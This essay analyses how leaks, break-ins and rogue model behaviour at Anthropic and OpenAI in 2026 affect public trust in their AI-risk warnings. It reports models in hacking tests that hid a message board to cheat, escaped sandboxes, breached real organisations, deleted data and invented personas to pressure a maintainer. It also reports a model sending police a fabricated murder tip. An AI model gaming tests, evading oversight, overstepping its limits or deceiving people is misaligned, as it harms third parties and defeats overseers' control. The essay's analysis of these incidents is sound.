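# How security failures at safety-focused AI labs affect public trust in their risk warnings

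## Why would a lab's security failure affect whether its warnings are believed?

Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also warn the public that AI could cause a catastrophe. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2026, such companies leaked secrets, lost control of who could use a restricted model, and ran tests in which their models broke into other organisations' computers. How much these failures change people's response to the next warning depends partly on their trust in the company and partly on what the failure reveals about the danger, and these two factors can have opposite effects.

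A safety-focused lab is a company that builds advanced AI and makes reducing AI's dangers part of its public identity. Anthropic clearly fits this definition. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* opens with "Anthropic is an AI safety and research company", and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, uses the phrase "safety-focused labs".

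Anthropic's argument for building a technology it fears is that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one firm does, so it is better to have careful developers at the front than careless ones. Askell and colleagues call this "a calculated bet". They add that commercial success is central to the mission, because it pays for research on the most advanced models and gives Anthropic some influence over policy and the rest of the industry. The worst problems may also appear only in systems close to human ability, so somebody has to work with such systems to study them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes warnings part of the company's purpose, saying that if it turns out nobody can make these systems safe, its job is to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm".

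OpenAI qualifies as a safety-focused lab by its founding documents, though less clearly now. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), it would stop competing and start helping. The Charter was still on the company's website in 2026, but the company's emphasis has changed. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found that the mention of safety disappeared in 2024. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects that change with the company's restructuring into a for-profit business. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed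 out that the promise to step aside is missing from the principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026. However, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still lists preventing catastrophic harm among the company's responsibilities and says that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

Both companies' leaders warned about AI risks in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Later that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will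 slow down*).

### Why the public has to take the warnings on trust

Readers of Amodei's forecast have almost no way to check it, because most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish its work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. These are reasonable motives for secrecy, but the secrecy lets the people who issue the warnings decide how much of the evidence others see.

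Outside checks on the labs are growing. Amodei promised in September to give external evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. Even full access would help the public only indirectly, since people would then have to trust the assessors.

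Time is a further obstacle. A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day, and within a week or two anybody can see how good she is. The gravest AI warnings offer no such record. Anthropic's own view in 2023 was that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones right up until very powerful systems exist. If that is correct, several quiet years tell a listener little about whether the alarm was sound, and a sceptic will notice how convenient that is for whoever raised it. (Amodei's warning about the internet is better in this respect, because it has a date on it. The period he named runs from March to September 2027.)

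AI companies also gain financially from looking powerful, and a product looks more powerful when its maker fears it. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that many people have accused the labs of using danger as a roundabout form of marketing. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought the leading labs wanted complicated safety rules that only they could comply with, and he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's September essay would concentrate economic power in Anthropic's hands.

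In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's core views, Matuschak raised a milder version of the same worry, that Anthropic had explained at length why it was right to build dangerous systems without discussing the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who all stand to gain from going faster. Amodei has since addressed part of this concern. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say.

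The warnings could still be true, since people with an interest in saying something are sometimes right. Warnings can also hurt the labs, because they invite regulation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said in September that a shift of focus to safety would have a cost, but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That remark could support either a favorable or a cynical view of his motives.

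### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the account of trust that best fits this situation. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This fits the public's position fairly well, since the public has little ability to monitor or control an AI lab. The paper also separates trust from cooperation. People can cooperate with someone they distrust if a third party will punish cheating, which is one reason a person who has lost trust in a lab may want government inspectors.

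In their model, trust rests on three judgements about the other party, along with the truster's general readiness to trust anyone.

Ability is competence within a specific domain. People may trust a brilliant analyst with figures but not with an important customer.

Benevolence is a trusted party's wish to do good for those who trust it, apart from any profit motive. An example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague without being required to or rewarded for it.

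Integrity means following principles that the truster finds acceptable, and people judge it largely by whether actions match words. Consistency alone is not enough, since most people would not credit a firm with integrity for consistently putting profit above everything else.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also cite older persuasion research from Yale, which judged speakers' trustworthiness by whether they had a motive to lie. A lab that sells the technology it warns about starts at a disadvantage on that test.

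"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" describes one individual trusting another inside an organisation, so applying it to millions of strangers and a large company is a stretch, though a common one. One of its propositions is that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has had dealings that would show whether the other party means well. Most people know a lab through its chatbot and the news, and have had no dealings with its safety work. If the proposition carries over, a gap between what a lab says and what it does should damage trust in the lab more than a purely technical slip.

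### What can fail, and what each failure puts in doubt

Security failures at the labs take three forms: exposed information, unauthorised access, and a model acting outside its test environment.

Exposed information, meaning documents, code or data that a lab leaves where outsiders can read them, mostly raises doubts about the lab's ability at a fairly routine task. Ability is specific to a domain, so a lab might be careless with its file permissions and still be an excellent judge of what its models could do in the wrong hands. By Mayer and colleagues' account, the exposure should therefore reduce trust in the lab's warnings only a little. In practice, people may discount the warnings more, particularly when the company has built its reputation on being careful. The exposure also raises doubts about the lab's integrity if the material contradicts what the lab has told the public.

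Unauthorised access means that people use a model or system that the lab had closed to them. When a company holds a model back because of what it could do, it is publicly warning that the model is dangerous and promising to control who has it. A breach breaks that promise. It raises doubts about the company's ability to protect the model, and also about its integrity, since people may ask whether a company that believed its own warning would have guarded the model so loosely.

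A model acting outside its test environment is the newest of the three and the hardest to dismiss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Within weeks Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). A lab can't argue here that the failure belongs to a separate domain, because keeping AI under control is the skill that a safety-focused lab claims to have. Trust in the company's integrity also suffers if it has overstated its precautions. Jake Williams, a security researcher at IANS Research, said that Altman's description of the test system as "highly isolated" was either a cop-out or a marketing strategy.

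How a security failure affects judgments of a lab's benevolence depends on why it happened and how the lab responded. A leak or break-in does not prove ill will, since a clumsy lab may still wish everybody well. But people may doubt its good will if it skimped on security to release a product sooner, or if it was slow to tell the people it had harmed. Two failures of the same technical kind can therefore do quite different damage.

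The labs do not yet know how many such events there have been. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

### The company, the warning and the remedy

A warning from a safety-focused lab usually contains two claims, that AI is dangerous and that the lab is among those best placed to handle the danger. A security failure is evidence against the second claim but may not be evidence against the first. If a model has broken out of a test, that failure is evidence for the first claim. Whether listeners separate the two claims or reject both is a question of psychology that logic alone cannot settle.

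It helps, then, to separate three things that a failure might change. Trust in the company is a person's willingness to rely on the lab's competence, good will and honesty. Belief in the warning is how likely the person thinks the harm is, whatever they think of the lab. Support for action is how far they favour doing something about it, such as compulsory testing or a slower pace of development. Here is how an imaginary newspaper reader might answer questions on the first two:

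- Before the break-in: trust in the lab, 7 out of 10; chance of a serious AI disaster within ten years, 5%.
- After the break-in: trust in the lab, 3 out of 10; chance of a serious AI disaster within ten years, 15%.

Her answers are consistent. She has learned that the lab cannot contain its models, and also that the models will do the sort of thing the lab had warned about. A leaked memo would probably have changed only her trust in the lab. The opposite pattern is just as possible. After ten quiet years, people might trust a lab with a spotless record more and worry less. A survey that asks only about trust or only about worry will miss this. For example, when Axios and the Harris Poll ranked the reputations of America's most visible brands in 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, but neither rank measures whether people expect the disasters that Amodei and Altman describe.

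Some of the reactions to the Hugging Face break-in that Kahn and Forlini collected were about OpenAI, and others were about the danger of losing control of AI. Williams strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's laboratory and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again: "Total loss of trust moment." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for AI developers, said the break-in "should be a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, recalled that people had often dismissed such warnings as science fiction until recently. These views are compatible, since a person can distrust OpenAI and still take the danger seriously.

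Neither necessarily leads to support for action. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the break-in by calling for regular, mandatory and independent safety testing. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose own systems the models had attacked, instead wanted more open models with fewer restrictions. The leading American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack, because a request to study an intrusion looks much like a request to plan one, so the company had turned to a Chinese model that it could run itself. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, and would then owe some protection to the people who could no longer use them to defend themselves.

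## Which incidents contradicted what the labs had said about themselves?

An incident contradicts a lab only if it shows that something the lab said is false, and many of the labs' best-known statements are too general for that. In 2023 Altman and Amodei separately told a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to keeping AI from one day escaping human control. Altman spoke of "significant efforts to ensure safety is built into our systems", and Amodei said that Anthropic "aims to lead by example" (both quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, August 2026). A company can make significant efforts and still lose control of a model, so hardly any accident could prove Altman's statement false. An incident can contradict a more specific statement, such as a claim that a company has kept a certain model from the public or that a certain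 test has no connection to the internet.

### The security pledge of 2023

The most formal promise dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In one commitment, the companies promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against hackers and disloyal staff, and to limit which employees could access them. They did so because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its maker's permission.

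Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for published evidence from each company that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the three questions about weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. That average works out to eight of a possible 48 points, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

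A zero in this study means that a company published nothing to show it had kept the promise. The company may have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the signatories hardly build models at all. The study also used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so it excludes press reports and the events of 2026. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how safe the weights are. They do show that the White House set up no way for anyone to check, so the public had to take the security pledge on trust, much as it does the labs' risk warnings.

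No company has disclosed a theft of model weights in any of the incidents below. As far as outsiders know, the labs have kept the pledge as worded, and the incidents contradicted only the labs' statements about particular models and tests.

### Leaks and break-ins, 2023 to May 2026

The earliest incident became public in July 2024, when The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023, and also told the board, but they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a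 foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets.

The break-in at OpenAI was an ordinary lapse, and it happened before the company signed the White House pledge. OpenAI's silence about it is harder to excuse. When Altman testified in May 2023, and when OpenAI signed the pledge in July, its executives knew about the theft, but the public did not learn of it for another year. OpenAI had not promised to report such incidents, so it broke no commitment, but it was asking for trust while withholding information relevant to whether it deserved that trust.

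Anthropic had two leaks in March 2026, neither of which involved an attacker. It left details of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly accessible database, and Fortune revealed the model's existence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). Then, on March 31, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a file that led to the program's roughly 513,000 lines of source code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed within hours, and Anthropic withdrew the release and blamed human error. VentureBeat counted it as the second leak of this kind in 13 months and reported that Anthropic released such packages without human review.

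Both were ordinary lapses, since Anthropic had never claimed that its publishing process was leakproof. They did more harm to its reputation for care than to anyone else. OpenAI had a comparable flaw in Codex, its programming assistant, at about the same time, and handled it better. A researcher at the security company BeyondTrust found a way to make Codex reveal a user's login credentials for GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. OpenAI had finished fixing the flaw by February, before the findings became public on March 30.

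The next incident did break a promise. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it called the model too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their defences first. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private chat group also gained access, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to several AI companies.

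Bloomberg reported this about two weeks later and said the group had used the model continuously and still had access. The users had not tried to attack anyone with it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", wording that suggests it learned of the access from outside the company. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so somebody was bound to leak it. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but that was a guess.

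Lindner's point is a criticism of Anthropic's original promise, though it can be read as a defence of the company, because no one could have kept a secret shared so widely. Anthropic had told the public that the world was safer if only selected users had access to Mythos, but it could not say who had access. No harm is known to have resulted.

On Sunday, May 10, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a programme that uses its models to help defenders find security flaws. The next day, a worm (a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another) spread through a widely used set of open-source programming tools and infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The attackers took login credentials from some of the company's internal code stores. OpenAI announced this on Wednesday (Apostol, *OpenAI Addresses TanStack NPM Supply-Chain Attack Impact*). It said the attackers had not compromised user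 data, production systems or intellectual property (The Hacker News, *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates*, 2026). It nevertheless replaced the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine, which forced everyone using those applications to update them by June 12.

OpenAI had been tightening its defences after an earlier attack of the same kind, but the two computers had not yet received the new settings. This was an ordinary lapse, and the same worm exploited similar ones at many software companies. OpenAI disclosed the failure after two days, which is among the shortest intervals in this record. The launch of Daybreak made the breach embarrassing, but OpenAI was promising what its models could do for others and did not claim to be immune itself.

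### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began at least two months earlier. In May, a group of models that OpenAI staff were testing for hacking ability set up a hidden message board and began exchanging ideas for cheating on the test. They used the board through June and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff noticed that escape and cleaned up the affected system, but two days later the models got out again and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

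Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, told the Black Hat security conference that the company learned of the second escape only after Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. People familiar with the investigation similarly told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI (Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*). OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and gave a fuller account, including the earlier escape, at the conference on August 5.

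The models reached the live systems that run Hugging Face's service. Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that they also got into four other public services during the same test. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, over fears that hackers could use it to overwhelm defenders.

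Altman's description of the test system as "highly isolated" was partly true, since the models had to find a previously unknown software flaw to get out. But OpenAI's staff had already seen the models escape once, and they did not watch closely enough to catch a second escape two days later. The Decoder reported that several security experts WIRED consulted attributed the incident to human error in basic security. They may well be right, but a mundane cause does not make the broken assurance less serious. Of all the incidents, this one comes nearest to contradicting what Altman told the Senate, because OpenAI lost control of its models for weeks without knowing it.

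### Anthropic's three cases, and then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. It began the review on July 23 and stopped its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three cases. It notified the victims on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, only a week after starting the review. But the break-ins went back as far as April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

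In all three cases, Anthropic had given the model a common kind of hacking exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but the model did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database of customer or company records. Anthropic's July post mentioned several hundred rows of data. Its September account said that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and the July post had not mentioned any deletion.
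- Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the model that Anthropic had withheld in April, published a booby-trapped program on a public site from which programmers install software. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to enter one of its databases.
- A research model that Anthropic does not plan to release scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

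On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system. The model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). Anthropic's July review had missed the case because the company was in a hurry to publish and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records. Staff found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

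The open connection was an ordinary lapse, made worse because it happened four times. Anthropic conceded on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the test environment's settings. It had begun a company-wide security drive in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the drive overlooked the tests, especially outside companies' tests.

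In July, Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which means a mismatch between how a model behaves and what its makers intend. It argued that the models had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise, and that the newest model had stopped when it found out they were real, which gave grounds for "cautious optimism". In September it withdrew the first claim and weakened the second. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the newest model in the same way, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

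Anthropic wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims" about what the models believed based on what they had written. It found the error itself within six weeks and published the correction with the evidence. Readers who had accepted the July explanation still had reason to feel they had been reassured too early.

An older statement holds up better. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, rated the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 cases do not refute that, because they involved later models running without the safeguards in customers' versions, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Anthropic's admission that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" about behaviour this serious is more awkward, because a company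 that tests its models before release implies to customers that the tests will catch such behaviour.

### Tests by the British government and Meta

Outside organisations ran some of the tests. On July 28 the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems and shut the tests down within an hour. AISI published its *Incident Report* on August 4. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, 19 times in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

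In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided because a person was alert.

Nobody had promised to contain the models in this incident. AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet and had the developers' safety filters switched off, which was standard in its hacking tests. It acknowledged that its mistake was judging the risk acceptable for earlier models and not revisiting that judgement soon enough. The incident still counts indirectly against the labs' claims. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The labs had done that training, and AISI's confidence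 in it turned out to be misplaced.

Meta's case closely resembles the one involving Opus 4.7. Meta told a model to hack a fictional company in a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Irregular ran this test too and mistakenly left the model with internet access. Meta disclosed the incident by early August. Meta is not a safety-focused lab, and this was an ordinary lapse. The case is useful mainly as a comparison, because it shows that three of the summer's four disclosures by companies and governments did not depend on any one lab's culture, and two of them involved the same contractor's error.

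### The false police tip

On the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness account of an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms.

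Anthropic found the false tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days later, on October 7, and the public on October 9. In July, it had taken three days to notify the victims of its hacking tests. The police found the message marked as spam, so no detective had wasted time on it. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

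The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that the owner charged for. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It declined to name the organisations, at their request and to protect their systems, so outsiders can check that judgement only in Philadelphia, where the police confirmed it.

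These lapses in supervision do not contradict Anthropic's September statement that its search had found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins, because none of them was as serious. But the tip had been in the company's logs since July, and a reader in September could easily have taken the statement to mean that the search had found nothing else at all. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour that same month.

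### The incidents side by side

Outsiders exposed the failure in most of the cases where a lab had made a specific assurance. Bloomberg reported the access to Mythos, and Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. Anthropic found the break-ins by its own models, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The record also favors companies that don't look for failures. Anthropic has more rows in the table than any other company, partly because it had more failures to report and partly because it searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found. Nobody knows what the same search would find at a competitor that discloses less.

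| Incident | What the company had said | Who found it | Time until public | Known harm | Broken promise or lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system, early 2023 | Nothing specific; White House pledge came later | OpenAI; the press told the public | More than a year | Theft of technical details | Lapse, followed by silence |
| Anthropic's open database, March 2026 | Nothing specific | Fortune was first to report it | Unknown | Early news of Mythos | Lapse |
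| Claude Code source, March 31, 2026 | Nothing specific | An outside researcher | Hours | Exposure of Anthropic's own code | Lapse, and a repeat |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos, April 2026 | Mythos was too dangerous for general release | Bloomberg reported it | About two weeks | No known attacks | Broken promise |
| Worm at OpenAI, May 11, 2026 | Had just launched a security programme | OpenAI | Two days | Theft of credentials; forced updates for Mac users | Lapse |
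| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, May to July 2026 | AI would stay under control; test was "highly isolated" | Hugging Face | Weeks; earlier escape until August 5 | Break-in at Hugging Face and access to four other services | Broken promise |
| Anthropic's first three cases, from April 2026 | Afterwards: mainly an operational failure | Anthropic | Up to about four months | Three organisations breached; data taken and deleted | Lapse; Anthropic withdrew its explanation |
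| Anthropic's fourth case, January 2026 | As above | Anthropic, in August | About eight months | Settings changed; personal data read | Lapse, missed by the first review |
| AISI's tests, July 25–28, 2026 | AISI had allowed internet access | AISI | One week | None found | No promise of containment; trust in alignment training misplaced |
| Meta's test, public by early August 2026 | Nothing specific | Not stated | Not stated | One company breached | Lapse |
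| False tip in Philadelphia, July 18, 2026 | Nothing specific | Anthropic, in September | 83 days | One false record, marked as spam | Lapse, reported late |

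## How does an incident at one company become a public story about AI risk?

Hardly anyone outside the industry reads an AI lab's own incident report. People hear about a leak or a break-in from the news or a friend, after several other people have already decided what the event was about. The usual account of that process is *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which sets out to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes provoke enormous public reactions. Its main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The radiation probably killed nobody, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules, reduced the use of reactors around the world and turned more people against nuclear power.

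### From an event to its ripples

The process begins with a risk event, which can be an accident, a discovery of pollution or a report that somebody was exposed to something. People who were not there take it as a signal, meaning evidence about how big a danger is or how well the people in charge are managing it. The strength of the signal depends little on the number of victims. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident at a reactor, a genetics laboratory or an AI lab may cause a great deal if people conclude that nobody controls the hazard and that something worse could follow.

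Kasperson and colleagues listed five events likely to send a strong signal, and the message people might take from each. The last column below gives rough AI counterparts, which match the messages more closely than the events.

| Event in the 1988 list | Message people may take from it | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Report that industrial gases are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged | Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous to release |
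| Officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks and cannot be trusted | OpenAI's silence of more than a year about the theft from its messaging system |
| Waste has moved off a hazardous site | The managers are not in control | OpenAI's models reaching Hugging Face's servers |
| Scientists dispute the validity of a health study | The experts do not understand the hazard | Anthropic's withdrawal of its first explanation for its models' break-ins |
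| Regulators call a contaminant a very low risk compared with others | The managers do not care about the people harmed, or do not understand long-term effects | Anthropic's verdict of "minimal real-world impact" on cases that included the false police tip |

Only the ozone report is mainly about the danger itself. The other four messages are verdicts on the managers or the experts.

A signal reaches the public through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, which include the scientists who assess the risk, the company or agency responsible for it, journalists, campaign groups, and friends and colleagues. Each takes in only a fraction of the available information, interprets it, makes value judgements about it, such as whether somebody was negligent, and passes on a new message. The message can therefore change at every station, both when somebody takes it in and when they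 retell it. A station can also weaken a signal, which the framework calls attenuation. The standard examples in the 1980s were radon gas in houses and driving without a seat belt, serious dangers that most people worried little about.

Heavy coverage can make a risk seem larger, even if the coverage is balanced, because repeated stories remind people of earlier accidents and management failures. Public disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anybody understands the hazard. Dramatic claims can also make a risk seem larger, such as the warning reporters passed on during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Words also carry associations, as "dump" does for a waste site, and Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing such symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message.

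People then judge the event by rules of thumb and by their values, political groups take sides, and a place or a company may acquire a stigma that makes people avoid it. These reactions have further effects, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The effects reach the direct victims first, then the company or agency in charge, then other firms in the industry and sometimes other technologies. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were delighted at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter. Public reactions can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest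 phases of running a reactor.

AI labs fit this scheme imperfectly because a safety-focused lab both manages the hazard and warns people about it. In the nuclear and chemical cases, the company reassures people and its critics raise the alarm, so people who stop trusting the company tend to worry more. People who stop trusting a lab to manage the hazard also have reason to worry more, but those who stop trusting its warnings have reason to worry less. The framework has no rule for which will happen, and the outcome depends on how journalists and the other stations describe the failure.

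### Too loud compared with what?

The main objection to the framework, raised by the sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner in 1988, is that "amplified" presupposes a true size of the risk, which public reaction then exceeds. In *It was like the Titanic*, a James Hutton Institute blog post prompted by television coverage of a cruise ship in distress, a risk researcher asked whether an amplified risk is supposed to be louder or riskier. If it is louder, somebody has to say how loud it should have been. Researchers can count how often people write "Zika" on Twitter, but no scale exists for how many mentions are too many. If it is riskier, the metaphor fails because dangers that nobody talks about also get worse. The post gives the example of Grenfell Tower, the London block of flats that burned in 2017, where people agreed only afterwards that they had given the risk too little attention. The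 researcher also had the political worry that calling a risk amplified in practice means telling the people who fear it that they are overreacting.

Kasperson and colleagues anticipated some of this. They denied that there are "true" and "distorted" risks, and argued that public reaction could correct the technical estimate, which leaves out costs such as lost confidence in institutions. But they did not keep to that position. They set out to explain strong concern over events that technical experts rate as minor, and calling radon an attenuated risk requires an expert estimate to compare it with.

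Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, report a later reply by the risk researchers Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett, who suggested studying how groups come to hold views of a risk that other groups contest, without deciding who is right. This answers the objection, but the framework can then describe a disagreement about risk without being able to settle it. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues also accept that the framework is not a theory, and report the complaint that it is useful only after the event. A study of the American opioid crisis in the same journal issue found that the framework helped to organise the history but could not show whether society had responded appropriately.

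Experts disagree so widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe that nobody can show whether coverage of the Hugging Face break-in was excessive or insufficient. But observers can see whether the story grew or shrank as people passed it on, and whether it ended up being about the company or about the danger from AI.

### Does alarm in the news reach the public?

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, tested this in South Korea. They collected 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). The articles came from 115 outlets and appeared on Naver, the country's largest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected up to ten of the most-liked comments on each article, 68,393 in total, and used software to group the articles and the comments by topic.

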